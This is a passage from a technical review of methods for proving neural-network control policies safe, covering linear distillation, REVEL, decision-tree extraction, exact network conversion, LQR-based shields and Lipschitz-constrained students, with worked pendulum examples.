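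The one-variable loop η′ = 0.9η + w with a limit of 90° shows both possible outcomes. With gusts of up to 1°, a lean of 90° becomes at most 82° at the next step, so the first round removes nothing and every permitted state is safe. With gusts of up to 9.5°, a lean of 90° can become 90.5°. The first round cuts the interval to 89.4° on each side, and the second cuts it to 88.8°. Each round removes more than the last, and after 28 rounds no states are left.

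Wang and Axehill also prove a condition that predicts the second outcome. For a stable loop with bounded disturbances and a closed set of permitted states, the largest safe set is non-empty exactly when the permitted states contain the smallest closed set that the disturbed loop never leaves. In the example, with gusts of 9.5°, that smallest set extends 95° on each side and only 90° is permitted, so the largest safe set is empty.

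The method applies when the limits are flat boundaries, as they are for the pendulum's angle and velocity. It also handles a matrix M that varies within a known range, for example because the pendulum's mass is uncertain. The calculation doesn't always finish in a finite number of rounds, but Wang and Axehill give conditions under which it does. If the calculation showed that an unverified student was safe, the failure to verify it would be the verifier's fault, whereas finding unsafe starting states would mean that imitation was at fault.

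Fitting new students with built-in damping to the same network would test imitation directly. Havens and Hu's stability constraint might not be enough, because stable students can come arbitrarily close to the undamped one. On the example pendulum, a least-squares fit under this constraint would push the velocity gain towards zero. Their stronger robustness constraint would keep the gain away from zero.

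Palan and colleagues' Kalman constraint also builds in damping. It requires the fitted controller to be optimal for some quadratic cost on the state and action. In their random-system experiments, students fitted under it never had infinite cost. On the example pendulum, every stabilising controller that meets the constraint has a velocity gain of at most −2. The one closest to the van der Pol teacher on the teacher's cycle is u = −2η − 2ω. Its average squared difference from the teacher is about five times that of the undamped student, but it brings the pendulum to rest and keeps it safe under pushes of 0.01. If refitting the movement-trained networks under this constraint produced students that the same tool could verify, that would show that the original imitation procedure had missed them.

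## Using several linear controllers, or a decision tree, instead of one

A linear student can't copy a sustained swing because it applies the same velocity gain to small and large swings. A controller made of two linear pieces can amplify small swings and damp large ones.

### Two pieces can hold a swing

On the previous section's slow pendulum, whose angular acceleration is η + u, the student fitted to small swings made every swing grow, and the one fitted to large swings brought the pendulum to rest. A made-up controller can combine the two:

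u = −2η + 0.75ω if η² + ω² < 0.64

u = −2η − 0.56ω otherwise.

The sum η² + ω² measures the size of the swing. In continuous time it grows at the rate 1.5ω² inside the circle of radius 0.8 and shrinks at the rate 1.12ω² outside it. Unless it starts upright and at rest, the pendulum therefore ends up swinging with an amplitude of 0.8 radians (46°) and a top speed of 0.8 radians per second, about half of what the limits allow. A swing of 0.2 radians grows to this size in about four seconds.

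A polynomial of degree 4 proves the controller safe when there is no disturbance:

E = (η² + ω² − 0.64)² − 1.

On the starting states of the distillation test, E is at most −0.59, and on the unsafe states it is at least 2.3. E never rises, because the size of the swing always moves towards 0.8, where E is lowest. Pushes of 0.01 hardly change the result, because damping starts as soon as the swing passes 0.8, so the pushes can enlarge the swing by less than 0.001 radians.

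A single split is therefore enough to represent safe movement on this pendulum, and the proof needs no higher degree than Zhu and colleagues normally use. But a distillation procedure still has to find the split, and it may impose conditions on each piece that rule out this controller.

### Splitting the starting states

When Zhu and colleagues can't prove one linear controller safe from all the starting states, their tool looks for several controllers that cover the starting states together. It works as follows:

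1. Pick a starting state that no proved invariant contains yet.
2. Fit a linear student to the network, using all the starting states, and try to prove it safe.
3. If the proof fails, keep only the starting states near the chosen one, then fit and try again. Halve the distance after each failure.
4. If the proof succeeds, store the student with its invariant.
5. Repeat until the stored invariants contain every starting state.

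Zhu and colleagues call the state picked in step 1 a counterexample. It is only a state without a proof so far.

The finished controller checks the stored invariants in order and applies the student for the first invariant that contains the current state. Each student keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the next state always lies in at least one invariant. The union of the invariants is therefore an inductive invariant of the combined controller.

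Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With position x and velocity y, its equations are

rate of change of x = y

rate of change of y = −0.6y − x − x³ + u.

The position x starts between −2.5 and 2.5 and the velocity y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if either variable reaches 5 or −5. The tool first found the student u = 0.39x − 1.41y, but its invariant left out some starting states, such as x = 2.249, y = 2. From that state the tool found a second student, u = 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together covered all the starting states. With the published coefficients, the first invariant contains the two left corners of the starting rectangle and the second contains the two right corners.

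According to Zhu and colleagues, neither student enforces safety from all the starting states by itself. That holds for the two proofs, but a single linear controller can keep this oscillator safe. The controller u = x cancels the linear part of the spring, and the polynomial

E = y²/2 + x⁴/4 − 12

then proves it safe in continuous time. E is at most −0.2 on the starting states and at least 0.5 on the unsafe ones, and it changes at the rate −0.6y², so it never rises.

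The first student is also safe from every start. The energy of its loop is y²/2 + 0.305x² + x⁴/4, which is at most 13.7 at the start, and a speed of 5 requires at least 12.5. To reach that speed, the oscillator would have to lose less than 1.2 units of energy on the way from its starting position towards the centre, but the damping would remove more than 5. The second piece was needed only because the tool had not found a proof covering all the starts.

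The table shows the four benchmarks that needed more than one piece, with the eight-car platoon for comparison.

| Benchmark | State variables | Linear pieces | Time to find and prove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s |

A larger system doesn't necessarily need more pieces, since eight cars needed fewer pieces than four cars did. We also can't infer from the number of pieces how many safety requires. Zhu and colleagues inferred from the pendulum's three pieces that a single safe linear controller is difficult or impossible to derive under the 23° limit. But on the round-number pendulum from the first section, u = −12.05η − 5.87ω keeps the rod's lean within 22° from any start within 20° and 20° per second. Their pendulum has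 a different mass and length, so this doesn't refute their claim, but the extra pieces may again have been needed more for the proof than for keeping the pendulum safe.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may never finish. The distance in step 3 can shrink forever, and nothing limits the number of uncovered starting states. If the loop finds no proof even for a very small region, they suspect that the network itself is unsafe from that starting state or that the linear form is too restrictive. The loop always finished on their own benchmarks.

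This loop can't produce the two-piece swing because it needs a separate invariant for each piece. The piece that pushes outward has none, since by itself it drives the pendulum past its limits. The proof for the swing works only when it covers both pieces together.

The order of the linear controllers also limits switching. Once the state enters the invariant of the first controller on the list, it never leaves, and from any other invariant it can only move up the list. With three controllers, a run can switch at most twice before it stays with one. In a linear system with persistent disturbances, that final controller has to be stable, so the system comes to rest when the disturbances stop. Adding controllers this way can extend a proof to more starting states, but it can't reproduce sustained movement.

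Shrinking the region around a starting state near upright can make a least-squares fit worse, because short recordings from there are mostly growing swings, which raise the fitted velocity gain.

Xiong and Jagannathan call their fifty students per reward linear controllers but don't say whether the tool was allowed to split the starting states. If it wasn't, their result of 0 out of 50 applies only to single controllers. They agree that a single verified controller usually can't guard the whole state space. In their separate timing comparison, the tool was allowed to split the starting states and still timed out on most benchmarks.

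### Proving the student safe while fitting it

Zhu and colleagues fit a student first and then try to prove it safe. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) instead starts with a controller already proved safe and replaces it only with others that are also proved safe. Its system, REVEL, also protects the network during training, when the network tries many bad actions.

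An engineer first supplies a simple safe controller and its proof, which together form a shield. REVEL then repeats three steps:

- *Lift*: train a network to imitate the current shield.
- *Update*: improve the network by reinforcement learning, while the shield replaces any action that could lead out of the invariant in the worst case.
- *Project*: fit a new shield to the improved network, choosing only among controllers that can be proved safe.

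The shields are piecewise linear, with flat boundaries between the pieces. The projection step refines a shield by cutting a region in two with a plane, fitting a safe linear controller on each side, and keeping the result if it is closer to the network than the best shield so far.

Each of these fits uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that encloses all reachable states in simple sets such as boxes. REVEL applies it to a range of gains at once, so one proof covers every controller in the range. It then adjusts the gains slightly to make the controller behave more like the network. If the new gains fall outside the proved range, REVEL moves them back to the nearest point inside and computes a new range from there.

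The one-variable pendulum from the first section shows the effect. Its angle follows η′ = 1.1η + 0.1u + w, with gusts w of at most 1°. For the controller u = kη, the interval from −20° to 20° is an invariant for every k between −20.5 and −1.5. Suppose u = −η fits the network's actions best. Plain imitation returns k = −1, and a steady 1° gust takes the rod from 0° to 90° in 90 steps. Restricting the fit to the proved range gives k = −1.5, which imitates the network less closely but is safe.

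A procedure of this kind starts with a proved controller, so it always ends with one. If the network was trained to move, the shield may imitate it badly and override it often, but a result like 0 proved out of 50 can't occur.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated tasks, several of which require movement within a safety limit. In one, an underpowered car has to rock in a valley to climb the hill on the right without going over the crest on the left. In another, a pendulum has to swing up to vertical without exceeding a speed limit. In a third, a car has to drive around an obstacle and back. In the car tasks, staying still would be safe but would not reach the goal.

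On four of the ten tasks, REVEL outperformed a version of itself that kept the engineer's original shield. Two of these improvements were very large, including the one on the task with the car in the valley. In a task where a robot has to drive around an obstacle, the fixed shield kept the robot safe but left a sharp bend in its path where the shield took over, while REVEL's path was smooth.

Without such proofs, DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning method, and CPO, a method designed for safety constraints, each broke the limits during training in eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum, DDPG broke them 92 times per run on average and CPO 9,906 times. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG, or better, on seven of the ten tasks.

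The proofs took most of the computing time. On eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its time computing new shields. On one of these tasks, computing five shields took about seven hours. The pendulum's five shields took less than two minutes, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to its simple safety requirement.

These results are encouraging for networks that have to move, but the guarantee is weaker than the one Zhu and colleagues seek. In the experiments, each proof covers a fixed number of steps. The student in the previous section, whose swing takes three minutes to leave the safe range, would pass a check that covered a shorter period. Anderson and colleagues also built the first shield and the worst-case models of the dynamics by hand. Their theoretical guarantee on performance weakens as the shield intervenes more often, because the network learns nothing useful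 from actions it didn't choose.

Xiong and Jagannathan say that three methods often fail to produce a verifiable linear controller when objectives become complex: REVEL, the method of Zhu and colleagues, and a method by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021). Xiong and Jagannathan describe the last as another search for a family of linear controllers with barrier certificates and a counterexample loop. But their test with two rewards used only Zhu and colleagues' verification tool, so it doesn't show that the other two methods fail. REVEL also differs in the step that matters here, because its projection never fits an unverified student.

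### Decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, such as whether the angle is above a threshold. Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which contains either a fixed action or a linear formula for computing one. With enough tests, a tree can approximate very complicated behaviour, but because each leaf is so simple, a solver can check the tree piece by piece.

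Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, distil networks into trees with an algorithm called VIPER. It extends DAgger, which labels the student's own states with the teacher's actions, by giving more weight to states where a mistake is expensive. The weight of a state is

(future reward under the teacher) − (future reward after the worst action).

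The second term assumes that the teacher resumes control after the one bad action. If the worst action loses 1 point in one state and 10 points in another, VIPER samples the second state ten times as often when it trains the tree.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why a student's disagreements with its teacher should be weighted by the reward they lose. The teacher walks left and, just before the end, moves down to reach the largest reward. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher in every state but one, yet it misses the turn and gets no reward. A student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but collects a nearly equal reward at the other end. The second student is better, but counting disagreements without weighting them would select the first.

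Smaller decision trees are easier to verify. In the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as input, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while plain DAgger needed 7,967.

VIPER's weights depend on the reward the teacher was trained on. If that reward also encourages movement, a state in which the pendulum is about to stall can count as critical even though it is safe. VIPER therefore doesn't resolve an objective mismatch by itself.

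#### A proof for a system that never settles

Bastani and colleagues proved a tree correct for a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off the walls and the player must not let it pass the paddle. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games. Because the ball never stops, they couldn't use a proof that relies on the system settling into a fixed state. They instead set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same reasoning applies after each return, so the game never ends.

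The solver found an error in under five seconds. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, so distillation had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues fixed it in two separate ways, by adding a question at the top of the tree and by making the paddle slightly longer. In both cases the solver then proved that the player never loses.

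The same type of argument could apply to a swinging pendulum, by proving that each swing ends in the set of states where it began. Movement alone therefore doesn't prevent a proof. In Pong, however, the objective and the safety requirement are the same, because the player earns points by not losing.

#### A network trained for safety and movement

In another experiment, closer to Xiong and Jagannathan's test, Bastani and colleagues trained a network to move a cart to the right while keeping a pole upright on it. They compared this task to making a robot run as fast as possible without falling. The force on the cart could take only two values. A decision tree with one question and two leaves earned the full reward, and the solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up.

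The result is the opposite of the 0 out of 50, but the proof covers only ten time steps and uses linearised dynamics. Ten steps can be a very weak requirement. On the round-number pendulum, with the 90° limits and steps of 0.01 seconds, even a controller that does nothing would pass, because the falling rod reaches only about 41° per second in that time. Movement also conflicts less with safety for the cart than for the pendulum. The cart can travel steadily to the right while the pole stays almost still, but the pendulum's movement reward requires changing the angle that the proof has to bound.

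Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove a stronger property, that the system settles. They trained a network to keep the pole up without moving the cart, then distilled it into a tree. Both earned the full reward, but the proof failed because neither was stable. The reward only required the pole not to fall. They then replaced the network with a teacher computed from the equations of motion and designed to make the system settle. The new tree again had three nodes, with linear formulas in the leaves, and they proved in 3.9 seconds that it was stable when the pole starts close to upright.

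That outcome supports objective mismatch as the explanation, even though no movement reward was involved, since the teacher's goal changed and the student's form hardly did. The comparison isn't clean, because the second tree could also use continuous forces.

### Converting the network exactly

All these methods can introduce errors because the student only approximates the network. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by converting a network into a decision tree that returns the same action for every input. The network still controls the system, and the tree is used only for the proof, so no shield or mismatch bound is needed.

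The method applies to ReLU networks that compute a score for each of a few fixed actions and take the action with the highest score. It starts with the whole input space and looks for a unit that is on for some inputs and off for others. A node in the tree then separates these two groups of inputs. The method repeats the search within each group, skipping any split that would leave one side empty. Once every unit's state is fixed, the scores are linear functions of the input. Further nodes compare the scores until only one action can be the highest-scoring, and that action becomes a leaf.

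In the paper's smallest example, a network chooses whichever of three actions has the highest score. It has one hidden unit, which outputs x₁ when the input x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The three scores are 0.001, 0 and the unit's output. The equivalent decision tree has two tests. It first checks whether x₁ is positive, and if not, it chooses the first action. If x₁ is positive, it checks whether x₁ exceeds 0.001, choosing the third action if it does and the first if it doesn't.

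Chang and colleagues tested the conversion on two control problems, driving a car out of a valley and balancing a pole on a cart. Every conversion took less than a minute. Using the tree instead of the network made verification up to 21 times faster for the car and up to twice as fast for the pole. The speedup grew with the number of layers in the network.

Long horizons remained difficult. The first method encodes all time steps in a single problem. For the car, the solver reached its limit of 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) beyond 38 steps with a network of only one hidden unit, and beyond 64 steps with the equivalent tree. For the pole, neither the network nor the tree could be verified beyond ten steps. A second method, which encloses the reachable states in a box every step or two, reached 200 steps for the car and 25 for the pole, but it accumulates the excess described in the first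 section.

The tree can also become very large. Chang and colleagues prove that its size grows only polynomially with the width of the layers, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs and the number of layers. Their pole controllers had one or two hidden layers of eight units. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum network is far larger, and its first layer alone can divide the input space into up to 28,921 regions. The network outputs a continuous torque, so each leaf would need a linear formula instead of a fixed action.

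If the movement-trained pendulum's network were converted exactly into a decision tree, any violation found in the tree would also be a violation by the network. But exact conversion can't make an unsafe network safe, and if the network is safe, the proof still has to cover all of its behaviour.

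## Computing the safe linear controllers from the dynamics instead

Distillation, REVEL and decision trees all use a trained network to shape the simpler controller. Xiong and Jagannathan instead compute linear controllers from the equations of motion before training any network, and prove a combination of them safe. They then train a network on the other goals, such as keeping the pendulum moving, and the verified controllers override it when necessary. The network's reward can't invalidate the proof, because the proof doesn't involve the network.

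### The linear-quadratic regulator

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard recipe for controlling a linear system. The designer gives every step a cost,

xᵀQx + uᵀRu,

where the matrix Q sets the price of being away from the target state and R sets the price of acting. For the pendulum with a diagonal Q, this is q₁η² + q₂ω² + ru². LQR returns the controller with the lowest total cost over an unlimited run, and that controller is always linear.

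The one-variable pendulum, η′ = 1.1η + 0.1u, shows how the calculation works. Suppose the lowest possible total cost from angle η is pη², with p still unknown. The cost of one step plus the lowest cost of everything after it is

qη² + ru² + p(1.1η + 0.1u)².

This sum is lowest when u = −0.11pη/(r + 0.01p). With this action the sum must equal pη² again, which gives a quadratic equation for p. For q = r = 1 the positive solution is p = 25.9, which gives the controller u = −2.26η without simulation or trial and error.

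Only the ratio of q to r affects the gain. The last column of the table gives the lean eventually reached under a steady gust of 9° per step.

| q/r | LQR controller | Loop without gusts | Lean under steady gusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | u = −1.95η | η′ = 0.905η | 95° |
| 1 | u = −2.26η | η′ = 0.874η | 71° |
| 20 | u = −4.52η | η′ = 0.648η | 26° |
| 200 | u = −8.18η | η′ = 0.282η | 13° |

All four loops settle when the gusts stop. The two-variable pendulum also settles for any positive weights, so LQR can't produce the undamped controllers that result from copying a steady swing. LQR directly computes the kind of controller that Palan and colleagues' Kalman constraint allows.

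But with a limit of 90°, only the first of the four controllers in the table is unsafe. The cost doesn't include the limit, so LQR can't account for it.

Xiong and Jagannathan therefore compute a family of controllers with different weights. In their pendulum example, they draw the diagonal entries of Q at random between 0 and 20 and those of R between 0 and 10. Solving for slightly altered matrices A and B adds more variety. The proof is still valid because it uses the true model, regardless of how the gains were computed.

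### Choosing a schedule

The proved controller switches between members of the family every k steps, on a schedule that depends only on time. The tools of Zhu and colleagues instead choose a linear controller based on where the state is.

Xiong and Jagannathan illustrate it with three controllers for the pendulum, a run of 200 steps and a choice every 100 steps:

- K₁ = (−22.1, −10.4)
- K₂ = (−42.4, −22.4)
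- K₃ = (−20.1, −5.3)

After 100 steps, the reachable sets of K₂ and K₃ overlap the unsafe states but K₁'s does not, so the schedule starts with K₁. From there, K₂'s reachable set at step 200 lies inside those of the other two, so the schedule is K₁ followed by K₂.

Switching between controllers makes the reachable sets only slightly harder to compute. The verifier multiplies the matrices in the order of the schedule, adds the effect of the noise and, as with a single linear loop, encloses the result in a box only at the end. Alternating between two stable controllers can produce an unstable loop, but the verifier can detect this from the product of the matrices.

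If the box overlaps the unsafe states, the verifier computes a lower bound on the probability that the state is safe at that step, assuming that all starting states are equally likely. For example, if the starting angles have by then spread evenly over 20°, each degree holds at most 5% of the probability. If 1° of the box lies beyond the limit, the state is therefore safe with at least 95% probability. The bound becomes useless when the loop has squeezed the starting states into a narrow range, because the density can then be very high. Xiong and Jagannathan add a second bound for this case, based on the spread of the noise.

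A schedule's score is the sum of these probabilities over all steps. If it equals the number of steps, the schedule is proved safe. With ten controllers and a choice every 100 steps, there are 100,000 schedules for 500 steps and 10 billion for 1,000. Three rules shorten the search:

- If a schedule has already lost more probability than the best complete schedule lost in total, drop every schedule with the same beginning.
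- If two schedules reach the same switching time and one's reachable set contains the other's, drop the one with the larger set.
- If a schedule has been safe so far and its reachable set lies inside its own set at an earlier switching time, stop and accept it.

The second rule is sound because, whichever controllers are used next, the states reachable from the smaller set are a subset of those reachable from the larger one. The third rule also gives safety without a time limit, since repeating the controllers used between the two times leads only to states already checked. Xiong and Jagannathan instead keep using the last controller, which is equivalent only if one controller was active throughout that interval. They typically found a safe schedule after checking fewer than 2,000 candidates.

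### The shield

The proof assumes more noise than the real system has. Write w for the largest real noise in a variable and w′ for the larger amount in the proof. At each step the shield does the following:

1. Predict the next state under the network's action, and draw a box around it that extends w in each direction.
2. Predict the next state under the scheduled linear controller, and draw a box around it that extends w′ in each direction.
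3. Apply the network's action if its box lies inside the other box or the starting set. Otherwise apply the linear controller's action.

The network's box fits inside the linear controller's box if the two predicted states differ by at most w′ − w in each variable. In effect, the shield enforces a bound on the mismatch during the run, so nobody has to measure the network's largest mismatch in advance.

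Using the starting set restricts the network less. Every state in the set is safe for the length of a full schedule, so the network may take any action that keeps the system in the set. The schedule then has to restart from its first controller. In the example, K₂ is safe after 100 steps of K₁ but not from the starting set.

This second route makes movement possible. The pendulum's starting set extends to 18° and 18° per second, and the threshold reward is given for any speed above 5.7° per second. A network can therefore get the reward at almost every step by moving the rod slowly back and forth near upright, without needing the shield to allow any deviation.

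The shield is active in training as well as afterwards, so the network learns with its overrides in place.

### Results

Xiong and Jagannathan tested the method on 24 benchmarks with up to 224 state variables, and ran only the verifier on larger ones. They trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, once with the shield and once without. The table shows a selection. The last two columns give the shielded network's reward divided by that of the unshielded network and by that of the LQR controllers alone.

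| Benchmark | State variables | Time to find a proof | Training violations without shield | Reward against unshielded | Reward against LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.82 s | 1,437 | 2.65 | 8.59 |
| Drone in wind | 6 | 1.5 s | 864,467 | 3.35 | 4.54 |
| Car platoon | 15 | 3.1 s | 69 | 1.83 | 30.58 |
| Helicopter | 28 | 2.1 s | 30 | 1.04 | 1.49 |
| Two cart-poles | 8 | 1.3 s | 1,775 | 0.64 | 2.59 |
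| Four car platoons | 60 | 1.8 s | 1,863 | 0.60 | 15.94 |
| Eight helicopters | 224 | 70 s | 1,388 | 1.33 | 1.24 |

No violations occurred on any benchmark with the shield. The drone benchmark is useful because the wind changes over time, which a time-based schedule can handle.

The proofs were also fast. The largest system the verifier handled had 896 state variables and took 49 minutes on average over ten runs, though the times varied so widely that some runs must have gone well over the nominal one-hour limit. The 2019 tool timed out on 13 of 20 benchmarks, but its task was harder because it had to imitate a network and search for a proof that holds for unlimited time.

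Xiong and Jagannathan report that the shielded network earned more reward than the unshielded one on 19 of the 24 benchmarks. It earned less on stacks of two and four cart-poles and stacks of two and four car platoons, where the ratio of shielded to unshielded reward ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. Size alone doesn't explain these losses, because the shield increased reward on the stack of eight cart-poles, where the ratio was 1.17.

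A shield only removes options, so a good enough unshielded network could behave exactly like the network and shield together. The higher reward with the shield must therefore come from training, presumably because the network spends less of it in unproductive states. If the pendulum's reward was the threshold formula, which gives at most 1 per step, a ratio of 2.65 means that the unshielded network received at most 38% of the maximum. The ratio would then reflect PPO's poor performance without the shield as much as the shield's benefit. The reward ratios also have no error ranges.

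### How far the proofs reach

The benchmarks are linear models, some of them simplified from nonlinear systems. The pendulum's noise bound of 0.015 per step is probably too small to cover the error from this simplification. On the round-number pendulum with steps of 0.01 seconds, the error from replacing sin η with η reaches the bound at a lean of 56°, leaving no room for real disturbances. Steady noise at the bound can hold the rod at 81° under K₁, where the error is nearly three times the bound. The error acts towards upright, so it may be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover it.

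A more serious doubt is that the formulas Xiong and Jagannathan print appear to assume that the same push repeats at every step, whereas real noise varies. They compute the total effect of the noise by multiplying one noise vector by one matrix. Under K₁, with noise of up to 0.015 in both variables, the round-number pendulum starting from rest never exceeds 86° per second if the push is constant. If the push on the velocity reverses at the right moment, the pendulum reaches 100° per second, which is over the limit. A network's deviations also vary from step to step, and the shield relies on the proof to cover them. The software may do more than the formulas show. If it doesn't, adding up the largest effect of each step's noise separately would repair the proof, but only for a smaller noise bound. The absence of violations in training is no evidence against the problem, because random noise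 rarely lines up in the worst way.

The proofs cover 500 or 1,000 steps, which is five or ten seconds at 0.01 seconds per step. This short horizon is less of a weakness for an LQR controller than for a distilled one. A distilled controller may let a swing grow for minutes before it breaks a limit, but an LQR loop is stable, so its reachable set approaches a final size. Under K₁ on the round-number pendulum, about 0.1% of the starting state remains after 500 steps, and a short calculation could bound all later growth of the reachable set. The guarantee also restarts whenever the system returns to the starting set.

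The largest systems are less impressive than their size suggests because they combine smaller models that don't affect one another. The one with 896 variables consists of 32 copies of the helicopter model, with slightly different limits and slightly rescaled actions. An engineer could verify each copy separately. At two seconds per helicopter, that would take little more than a minute instead of 49 minutes. Xiong and Jagannathan acknowledge that the parts could be treated individually and say they stacked them to test how the method scales. The tests show that the matrix calculations remain feasible at this size, but not that a safe schedule is easy to find when hundreds of variables interact. The largest single model tested has 28 variables.

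Xiong and Jagannathan also raised the noise until the proofs failed. On the pendulum, an increase from 0.015 to 0.0175 lowered the score from 100% to 97%, and the shielded network broke the limits 13 times in training, compared with 1,890 times without the shield. On the drone, the shielded network's violations rose from none to 1,076. The 97% is an average over steps, not the probability that a whole run stays safe, so it allows an average of up to 15 unsafe steps per 500-step run.

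The pendulum's failure probably isn't due to a weakness in LQR. If the noise acts on the angle and a step lasts 0.01 seconds, cancelling a constant push of 0.0175 radians per step takes an angular velocity of 100° per second, but the limit is 90° per second. Even with the maximum velocity opposing the push, a rod that starts upright passes 90° within nine seconds. No controller can prevent this, so a better method couldn't have restored the full guarantee for unlimited time.

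### The dispute over LQR

Zhu and colleagues had considered LQR in 2019 when discussing LQR-trees, a method that covers the state space with many LQR controllers and aims at stability. In their experiments, LQR controllers regularly violated the safety limits, which they attributed to LQR ignoring unsafe regions. Xiong and Jagannathan co-wrote the 2019 paper with Zhu, so they revised their own earlier view in the later method.

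The observation and the revision are compatible. An LQR controller picked without regard to the limits may well be unsafe, as the first row of the one-variable table shows, and two of the three controllers in Xiong and Jagannathan's example broke the limits within 100 steps. They therefore generate many controllers and keep only combinations that pass the proof. This works if safe combinations are common enough to turn up by chance. They are common enough for the pendulum, where checking one family takes 0.54 seconds and finding a proof takes 0.82, so one or two families usually suffice. The stack of eight oscillators needed about seven families on average. Random weights are a crude way to search, and for a system with tight limits the verifier might reject many families without ever showing that no safe schedule exists.

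The two papers also disagree about whether to separate safety from learning. Zhu and colleagues argued against it in 2019, with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability in mind. That method computes the safe states of a nonlinear system over its whole state space and becomes impractical beyond about five variables. They reasoned that a method that looks only at states the network tries to visit can handle larger systems. Xiong and Jagannathan separate the two and handle still larger systems, but only because they restrict the dynamics and the backup controllers to linear ones. Zhu and colleagues' argument still largely holds for systems with strongly nonlinear dynamics, and their tool accepts polynomial dynamics directly.

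### Whether a fixed shield holds the network back

A shield computed in advance doesn't take the network's goals into account or change as the network learns, so it may forbid safe behaviour that the network needs. REVEL, for example, did better on some tasks than a version of itself with a fixed shield. Xiong and Jagannathan's shield lowered the reward on four stacks, perhaps for the same reason, but they didn't compare it with a shield that adapts.

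Their shield is strict outside the starting set. Suppose the real noise on the pendulum is 0.005 and the proof allows 0.015. The predicted angular velocities may then differ by 0.01 radians per second, which on the round-number pendulum lets the network's action differ from the linear controller's by 1 radian per second squared. When the rod is at rest at a lean of 45°, K₁ applies about 17 radians per second squared, so the network can change the action by only 6%. If the real noise were as large as the proof allows, the network could not change the action at all. A network trained to swing the rod widely would spend most of each swing under the linear controller, which brings the rod back towards upright.

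Part of this strictness is avoidable, because the proof covers every state in the schedule's reachable set at the next step, not just those close to the linear controller's prediction. A shield that accepted any state in that set would be equally safe and much more permissive, but checking whether a box lies inside the set takes more computation than comparing two boxes.

Aegis, a later system from Shi, He and colleagues (2024), *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, combines LQR with adaptation to the network. It starts from an LQR controller and looks for starting states from which that controller would break a limit. To find them, it uses the maximal output admissible set, which contains every state from which a given linear controller keeps the system within its limits indefinitely. Each starting state outside the set is a counterexample,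 and Aegis changes the gains until none remain.

The resulting shield compares the network's action with a linear controller's instead of predicting states. For a quadcopter, the linear controller is u = −0.48η − 1.29ω, and its action replaces the network's whenever the two differ by more than 0.59. An optimiser sets this threshold for each network to minimise unnecessary overrides. On eight control systems, Shi and colleagues report that the shields corrected every unsafe action and intervened 1.5 times less often on average than those of the 2019 tool. They also took a third of the time to compute and added less than half as much running time.

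The threshold also needs a proof. The linear controller's safety covers the combined system only if its loop tolerates an error of up to 0.59 in any direction at every step. A network can use the same allowance to keep the system moving, by timing its deviations to the motion. Sustaining a larger swing requires either a higher threshold or weaker damping from the linear controller, and both leave less margin for the proof.

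## Proving the neural network safe without a linear copy

Zhu and colleagues fitted linear controllers in 2019 because the leading verifiers could not handle control loops containing neural networks when the dynamics were complex and the time unlimited. Proving the network itself safe would remove the need for a linear copy, and for asking how well the copy imitates the network. By 2026, researchers had produced such proofs for small systems, and some of the proofs covered unlimited time.

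Many verification tools solve a narrower problem, checking a network against a specification for it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between such tools. For a pendulum controller, a tool of this kind could prove that the torque stays below some value whenever the lean is under 10°, but this doesn't show where the rod will be after a hundred torques. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats control loops separately because their specifications concern the states of the physical system. Control loops also have their own competition, and its latest results are in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026).

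Manganaris and colleagues write that the complexity that made learned robot controllers useful also appears to limit how confident anyone can be in them.

### Networks that are easier to verify

One early idea was to distill the controller into another neural network. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019) train a student to imitate the teacher while keeping its Lipschitz constant small. This constant is the most the action can change per unit change in the state. They compute an upper bound on it by multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices.

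A large Lipschitz constant makes some verifiers slow. ReachNN, for example, replaces the network with a polynomial and bounds the error by comparing the two at sample points. The error bound between those points grows with the Lipschitz constant, so doubling the constant means the points must be twice as close together in every state variable for the same error bound.

Each training step computes two gradients, one for the imitation error and one for the Lipschitz constant. If they point in roughly the same direction, the step follows the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, the step reduces the imitation error in a direction that leaves the constant almost unchanged. Once the imitation error is small enough, reducing the constant takes priority.

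Fan and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with three state variables, which had to pass an obstacle and reach a target in 40 steps. The original network had a Lipschitz constant of 244.3, and ReachNN had not verified it after 13 hours. Verifying a student network with a constant of 13.1 took 78 minutes. For the same error from the spacing between sample points, the original network needs about 6,500 times as many points as this student. The original also reached the target safely in simulation, so the verification probably failed because of the verifier's limits.

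The benefit depends on the verification tool. Verisig, another verifier, failed after 18 steps even on a student with a constant of 17.1. On a simpler task, a third tool, Sherlock, verified networks with constants from 8.3 to 93.6 in six seconds each. The verified student turned more slowly than the original network and passed closer to the obstacle.

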